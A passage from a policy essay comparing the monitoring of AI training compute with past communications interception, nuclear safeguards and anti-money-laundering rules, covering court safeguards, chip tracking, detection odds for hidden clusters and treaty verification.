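| What the court allowed | Bulk interception in principle, and the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies | Bulk interception in principle, and the main features of the Swedish system |

The court required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve an operation at the start, and the authorities must assess at every stage whether each measure is necessary and proportionate. The operation also needs independent supervision and a review afterwards. Sweden already had a special court to approve interception, but review afterwards was weak. The inspectorate that reviewed the FRA's work also gave the agency its access to the cables, and gave no reasons for its decisions.

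Britain had also violated the right to freedom of expression, because its law did too little to protect journalists' sources. The law did not require independent approval for search terms connected to a journalist.

The court left the agencies considerable freedom. The approving body need not be a judge or see every search term. Britain and the Netherlands had argued that justifying search terms in advance would seriously weaken interception, so the court asked only for the categories of search terms. The 2001 resolution had suggested telling people, for example five years later, that an agency had intercepted their messages. The court considered this unnecessary if anyone who suspects interception can bring a complaint.

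Five of the 17 judges thought the court was too lenient about material from foreign agencies, though four of them otherwise agreed with the judgment in the British case (*Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, 2021). Verfassungsblog (2021), a legal blog, argued that the Swedish government could probably fix all three defects. If so, the ruling would change how the FRA intercepts traffic but wouldn't stop it.

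The court's comments on scale offer more support to people worried about the spread of surveillance. It observed that people now live much of their lives online, so bulk interception takes in far more than it did when the court last considered it. Even without reading any messages, an agency can combine records of contacts, movements and browsing into an intimate picture of a person. The court also warned that secret surveillance might destroy democracy in the name of defending it.

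The rulings took a long time. The Swedish foundation applied to the court in July 2008, a month after parliament passed the law, and waited almost 13 years for the final judgment. The British ruling concerned an act that Parliament had already replaced in 2016. If a system for monitoring AI began without adequate safeguards, it could run for a decade before a court required changes.

### Innocent sites and false alarms

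Extending AI monitoring to smaller sites would cover many more people who are not its targets. The world may have 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, and an even larger number of ordinary buildings have similar cooling equipment.

A fairly accurate detector would still produce many false alarms. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If a similar program checked 30,000 innocent sites and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, inspectors would have 1,500 false alarms to investigate. If there were also ten hidden sites and the program found them all, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false.

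The real error rate could be higher, because the 95 per cent figure comes from cooperative conditions and nobody has systematically tested such programs against people who disguise their work. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from electricity use. Many of the sites that were training AI would also be doing so legally.

Mueller argues that governing AI would mean controlling all of computing, and that this would restrict free expression, competition and experimentation. He also warns that some proposals would centralise power in ways that could "backfire on their proponents". These objections are weak against inspecting a few hundred enormous data centres, but much stronger against rules that cover people's own graphics cards.

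The type of monitoring matters as much as its reach. Counts of chips and kilowatts mostly reveal a company's business plans. But to learn how people use models on dispersed hardware, a government might have to inspect their questions and the models' answers. That would intrude on private life much as reading letters or listening to calls does.

### Pooled training and concentrated power

Developers of decentralised training aim to disperse compute. Toth and Oprisa argue that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier", which leaves independent projects relying on scarce capital and other people's data centres. They want many owners of ordinary graphics cards to be able to train a model together.

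Kryś and colleagues describe two possible benefits of decentralised training. Cheap models with many owners could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI companies. Decentralised training could also use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without its owners handing it over. The data could stay in its own country, which might make international projects easier.

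Monitoring could work against both aims. Owners would lose much of their independence if they had to move small clusters into shared, secure buildings, as Scher and colleagues propose. A licensing system would probably also favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff.

Decentralised training has not yet done much to spread power. Few people could afford the hardware to join Covenant-72B, and the largest companies can adopt any method that works well. Toth and Oprisa also have an interest in the argument, because they work for a company developing a decentralised training network.

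Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralisation by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models. If decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene. Decentralised models are still far behind, but whether society's defences are good enough is much harder to judge, and it depends on which abilities turn out to be dangerous.

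### Nvidia, China and control from abroad

Chip makers and foreign governments object mainly to controls inside the hardware. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator wanted an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and switching them off remotely. It also cited American lawmakers' proposals for tracking exported chips.

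The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the regulator had acted under laws on network security, data security and personal information. China presented its objection partly as a defence of its users' privacy, but it also had an obvious interest in keeping the United States from controlling its hardware.

Nvidia denied that its processors have backdoors in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written by its chief security officer, David Reber (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit and users could not remove. Nvidia's processors also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker who found the switch could do serious harm.

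Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Security researchers found serious flaws in it, and government access undermined users' trust. The 2024 break-in at American telephone companies, in which hackers reportedly reached the wiretap systems, supports his argument better.

Nvidia also had a commercial motive. The United States had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks before the summons, and the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips in China. Its objection was also limited, since Reber accepted monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use. Nvidia announced its own location tool four months later.

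Despite its concerns, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. But no American law required location checks then, so the approval does not show that China would accept chips that had them.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not require anything like a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area). A company could still install one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

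### Limits on size, location and use

The simplest way to protect people who are not targets is to exempt their hardware. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 required reporting of cloud clusters only if they exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, and had network connections above 100 gigabits per second. The Chip Security Act covers smaller quantities but excludes consumer hardware. A high size limit on specialised chips largely resolves Mueller's objection but leaves most decentralised runs unmonitored.

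Such a limit also has to last, and governments will face pressure to lower it as training becomes more efficient. It would be harder to gradually expand monitoring if each reduction required a vote in the legislature, instead of a decision by an executive body as in the EU. However, the US Congress and the Swedish parliament both voted to extend interception.

Location checks can protect privacy because they reveal a chip's region but not its building or what it is computing. Repeated checks on all of a company's chips could still show where it was expanding, so somebody would have to limit who saw the results.

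Legislators could write the Strasbourg court's safeguards into law before monitoring begins. They could name an independent body to approve searches for hidden hardware, list the kinds of data monitors may collect, and specify when monitors must delete it. Sweden's second defect would matter especially in a treaty, because the parties would pass information about their own companies to rival governments. But the Convention does not bind the United States or China, so neither would have to adopt these safeguards.

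### Designs that reveal less

Some technical designs could let monitors check compliance while learning little else. Ansari rates how close most of them are to use, and Dorsey describes the tests of location checks:

| Design | What the monitor learns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Chip-hours, types of chip, power and network use | Exists; companies already collect the data |
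| Warnings when a customer approaches a threshold | That the customer's total has passed a set level | Proposed; needs engineering but no basic research |
| Timed location checks | A chip's approximate region | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Proposed; needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a run followed the rules, ideally without revealing the model or its data | Proposed; needs research |

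The cloud companies' records and warnings don't cover hardware that people own themselves. To monitor that hardware, governments would need either inspections or the less developed designs at the bottom of the table.

H100s already have counters that record operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's basic software, so they would be poor evidence against a dishonest owner. One proposal would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. The blocks would hold an allowance of computing, and the chip would need a new licence to continue when the allowance ran out.

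Such a meter could enforce a limit without anyone seeing what the owner was computing. But whoever issued the licences could stop the chip by refusing to renew them, and Nvidia and China object to that kind of power. A meter that only counted operations would not give anyone this power, but monitors would then need another way to enforce the limit.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Had the work begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a government that wanted to monitor small, privately owned clusters would have to rely mainly on purchase records, inspections and informers, which reveal much more about the owners than on-chip mechanisms would.

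## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The interception agencies lost access to a large share of international traffic and then regained much of it. AI monitors can expect a similar recovery only if their situation resembles the agencies' in the ways that mattered, including why the activity moved, what the agencies were looking for, how much they could miss and still do their job, and whose help they needed.

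### Why training would move

Telephone companies moved to fibre because it was cheaper and better, and the agencies' targets moved with everyone else. AI developers have no such reason to leave large sites for small ones. Rahman calculates that hardware for a training run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much if a developer spreads it over many small sites with ordinary broadband.

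Large companies have a reason to use several big sites. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. In the United States, companies could connect their sites with "dark fibre", cable already in the ground but unused, so they might not have to dig conspicuous new trenches. But a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is still easy to see from above. This kind of dispersal is more like the arrival of narrower satellite beams, which forced the agencies to build more stations, than the move to fibre.

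The cost of dispersal is therefore a reason to expect the largest training runs to stay visible. That reason is weaker under a ban, because a developer who faced prosecution at a large site might pay three times as much to avoid it. A ban would also give that developer more time. While chips, methods and budgets improve quickly, a very long run makes little sense, because a rival can start later and still finish first. Rahman puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months in today's market, but at two years under a treaty that slowed progress. Under a ban, developers with something to hide would have the strongest reason to move to small sites, whereas traffic moved to fibre whether or not anyone wanted to hide it.

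The threefold cost is uncertain because Rahman's formulas are based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and some of the runs he simulates have up to 250 times as many. AI training would clearly be following the path of telephone traffic if a leading company chose many small sites for purely commercial reasons. Larger experiments that confirmed the extra cost would be good evidence that it was not following that path.

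### Passing messages and lasting chips

A satellite signal passed in a fraction of a second, and an agency that was not recording at that moment lost it for good. A chip lasts for years, needs power and a building, and has to be bought, so a monitor who misses it one month can still find the chip or a record of its purchase the next.

Baker and colleagues explain that high-end chips are easier to account for than the other resources AI developers need because they are both specialised and bulky. Training data and algorithms take up very little space. Electricity supply is hard to hide but has many other uses. *How to Catch a GPU* gives the example of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which together can draw about 10 gigawatts.

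Chsales records are one of the strongest arguments for monitoring chips and their owners instead of looking for buildings, and satellite interception had no equivalent. However, they help only until training ends. The finished model is a file, and Ansari notes that anyone who obtains the weights can copy them without the physical limits that apply to uranium. The largest models take up terabytes, which makes copying somewhat easier to notice, but a terabyte takes only about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Monitors who found the chips after the weights had been copied could prove a violation but could not undo it.

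Governments could test how much the durability of chips helps with tracking them by trying to trace the roughly one million that remain unaccounted for. The case for tracking chips would be much stronger if most of them turned up, but if hundreds of thousands stayed missing, that would show that chips are too easy to lose despite their durability.

### How much a monitor can miss

An intelligence agency can do useful work with a fraction of the traffic. Suppose it collects a random 5 per cent of all messages. If a target sends 50 messages, the agency has a 92 per cent chance of collecting at least one, and one may be enough to reveal a contact.

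Some AI monitoring can tolerate gaps just as well. An analyst estimating a rival country's computing capacity can miss many small sites and still get the total roughly right. The European and Californian laws would still be useful if one company escaped notice for a few months. But a ban on dangerous models could fail if monitors missed a single project.

The effect of dispersal on a ban depends on whether monitors need to find one site or all of them. Suppose there are *n* hidden sites, monitors have the same chance *p* of finding each, and finding one does not affect their chance of finding another. Then:

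chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of finding all = pⁿ

| Hidden sites | At least one found (10% chance each) | All found (10% chance each) | At least one found (90% chance each) | All found (90% chance each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Practically zero | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

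If one developer spreads a run over ten sites, monitors may need to find only one of them to open an investigation. Even with a 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they would probably succeed. But if ten separate groups each run a secret project at a single site, the ban works only if monitors find all ten. With a 90 per cent chance of finding each, they would miss at least one about two times in three. Monitors should therefore worry more about a growing number of groups able to train a dangerous model than about one group using more sites.

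However, smaller sites are harder to find, which could cancel the advantage. Suppose monitors have a 90 per cent chance of finding one large site. If the developer divides it into ten, the monitors' chance of finding at least one falls only if they have less than a 21 per cent chance of finding each small site. With 100 sites, that threshold is 2.3 per cent. Satellites could easily do worse than that against containers of 100 chips, but informers might do better, because a dispersed run needs more staff.

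The formulas assume that the chance of finding one site doesn't depend on whether the others are found, which is wrong for sites training the same model. They may share a disguise or a government that protects them. Suppose there is an even chance that the disguise defeats every search, and that otherwise monitors have a 20 per cent chance of finding each site. The average chance per site is still 10 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one of ten falls from 65 to 45 per cent. However many sites the developer adds, the chance of finding at least one can never exceed 50 per cent.

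Links between sites can also help monitors. Rahman points out that a surprise inspection of one site can produce evidence that exposes the whole operation. If finding one site always exposed the rest, the chance of finding all ten sites in the 10 per cent example would rise from one in ten billion to 65 per cent. Inspectors would then have to act against all the sites at once, because newer training methods allow a run to continue after losing some of them.

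Using several search methods raises the odds in a similar way. Three methods that each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a site have a 66 per cent chance together, provided they fail for different reasons. The combined chance is lower if the same tactic defeats more than one method, as a buyer hiding behind a shell company might defeat both sales records and bank records.

These percentages are illustrative. A government could measure the real ones by setting up hidden clusters and asking a separate team to find them. Until one does, the low tolerance for gaps favours the view that monitors will lose sight of training, at least under a strict ban with a low threshold.

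### Cable landings and chip factories

The agencies regained access because most international traffic passed through a few buildings. AI monitors have a similar advantage because so few companies make advanced chips. But a chip leaves its factory only once, so a registry that starts there misses the chips already sold, whereas a splitter installed at a cable landing station copies later messages from both old and new customers.

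Geography also makes chips harder to monitor than cables. The United States and Britain could tap cables on their own soil, but the chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so several governments would have to cooperate to track every chip.

Chip manufacturing may not stay this concentrated. Ansari describes disagreement among analysts about China. Some consider its manufacturing generations behind in areas such as lithography (the printing of circuits), while others think its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, manufacturing and training disperse enough by about 2032 for governments to lose their leverage over chip makers, compared with around 2036 in the optimistic one. On-chip meters may not be widespread until 2031 to 2034, so they could arrive too late.

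Using this leverage might also make it end sooner. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own chips. For now, the concentration of chip making clearly favours people who want to track chips, but their position would weaken if a growing share of the world's AI chips came from factories whose governments stayed outside the system.

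### Help from companies and consent from states

ECHELON needed no help from the people it monitored. The cable programmes needed the telephone companies' help but not their customers' consent. Monitoring compute through a chip registry or an inspection treaty needs the cooperation of those being monitored, because owners have to declare their hardware and states have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable buildings.

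AT&T's cooperation is a poor guide to how AI developers would behave, because AT&T gave the government other people's secrets, while a developer that declares its chips reveals its own, possibly to a rival state. Cloud companies are closer to AT&T's position when they report on customers who rent their hardware. The history of cable access therefore supports moving monitoring to cloud companies when developers rent their compute, but it gives much less reason for optimism about monitoring hardware that developers own.

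States may be even harder to persuade. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote switches and location locks, much as China objected to alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20. One proposal would share control by requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve certain training runs, but nobody has put such a system into practice.

Consent would also make monitoring much easier technically. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. If a government admits inspectors, monitors do not have to wait for secure chips to be developed.

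The best evidence on whether monitoring by consent can work would be what governments and companies do. If Congress requires location checks on exported chips, sales figures will show whether foreign buyers accept them. If the United States or China admitted the other's inspectors to a large data centre, that would be far stronger evidence that such monitoring can work. Without consent, anyone monitoring a hostile state is in much the same position as the agencies that intercepted satellite traffic, limited to what they can observe from outside.

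### Finding a chip and knowing what it does

Just as a cable tap does not decrypt the traffic, a location check does not show what a chip is computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts compute monitoring with nuclear inspections, which can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computing from prohibited computing.

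A cooperative owner can still prove a good deal. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a record of its jobs and the other side re-runs some of them on computers that both sides trust. The owner then tries to show that the chips had too little unexplained time for a prohibited run.

The accounts would have to be very complete. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100-equivalents reach their prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so the owner would have to explain all but about 3 per cent of a year's computation. If ten such sites might be training one model together, each could leave only 0.3 per cent unexplained.

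If an owner could not provide this assurance, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require the chips to stay off while inspectors or approved devices confirmed they were not running. The draft's precedents include more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment at nuclear facilities. An agency that could not read an encrypted message had no comparable way to remove the risk. But switching off a data centre is expensive, so Baker and colleagues would reserve it for emergencies. If the evidence were ambiguous, monitors would first ask for an explanation and then investigate more closely.

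Without the owner's cooperation, the problem is much more like encryption. GCHQ learned a lot from records of who contacted whom, and the equivalents for AI would be power use and network traffic. Rahman doubts that traffic would reveal a dispersed run, because the data exchanged could be small enough for a household connection to carry.

Monitors cannot easily see what chips are doing, which is a reason to expect that they will lose sight of training wherever owners refuse to help. The obvious remedy is to look more closely at what people compute, and that strengthens the case for limits on monitoring. Researchers could measure the problem by asking one team to disguise prohibited training as ordinary work and another to identify it.

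### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a better model than ECHELON for monitoring by consent. States declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA tracks it from production to storage and checks the accounts with inspections, cameras and environmental samples. It distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete, which is harder for both uranium and chips. Baker and colleagues based their framework for AI on this distinction.

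The IAEA has had some success with both tasks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the agency's discovery of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and of undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. An exiled opposition group had already publicly named sites in Iran, which suggests that informers matter even to a technically advanced inspectorate.

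Unlike chips, nuclear material is radioactive and can leave traces after somebody moves it, which helps inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that the same is not true of checking what an AI system can do. Counting chips avoids that problem as long as compute remains a reasonable guide to a model's abilities.

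Physics also fixes roughly how much material a bomb needs. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA uses a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which, unlike a compute threshold, does not have to fall every year.

Iran also shows that inspectors' records go out of date when they lose access. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported in June that the IAEA had been unable to inspect the Iranian facilities affected by the war of June 2025. The agency's latest estimate of Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot establish how much Iran now has or where it is. A chip registry would also go out of date if a state stopped cooperating, probably faster, because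 owners regularly buy new chips.

The political history is discouraging too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

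States accept nuclear safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, so an AI agreement would probably need to offer something similar. Hatz describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and limit other states' access to chips. Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI has far more uses than a bomb, that private companies develop much of it and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a precedent can still be a useful warning about what will not work.

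### Rules against splitting payments

Nuclear safeguards offer little guidance on developers who split a training run among several cloud companies, but banks have dealt with a similar tactic for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large one into several smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Ansari cites an AI equivalent from a RAND study. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

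American law makes structuring a crime in itself, even if the money is legal, and banks add up a customer's cash transactions in a day before comparing them with the threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty similarly counts distant chips as one cluster when they work on the same job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes this kind of counting as fairly easy for a cloud company whose customer uses several of its data centres. It is much harder when the customer uses several companies, because they would have to share commercially sensitive records without breaking competition law.

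In one way, AI regulators have an easier task than bank regulators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that relatively few organisations want very large amounts of advanced compute, so a government team could investigate and spot-check them directly. This advantage would shrink as lower thresholds brought more customers under the rules.

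International rules against money laundering are also easier to copy than nuclear safeguards. Governments in the Financial Action Task Force agree on common standards and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. Ansari suggests starting with similar rules for cloud companies, because the technology for a full treaty is still years away.

Money-laundering rules are a poor model for monitoring hardware that developers own. Large sums usually have to pass through a bank, which can report them, but once a developer has bought its own chips, there may be no outside company with anything to report.

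Anti-money-laundering rules also miss most laundered money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized much less than 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Governments keep the rules because they make crime more expensive and leave records for investigators. A reporting law such as the EU AI Act could be worthwhile for the same reasons even if it missed most violations, but a treaty meant to prevent every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP could not.
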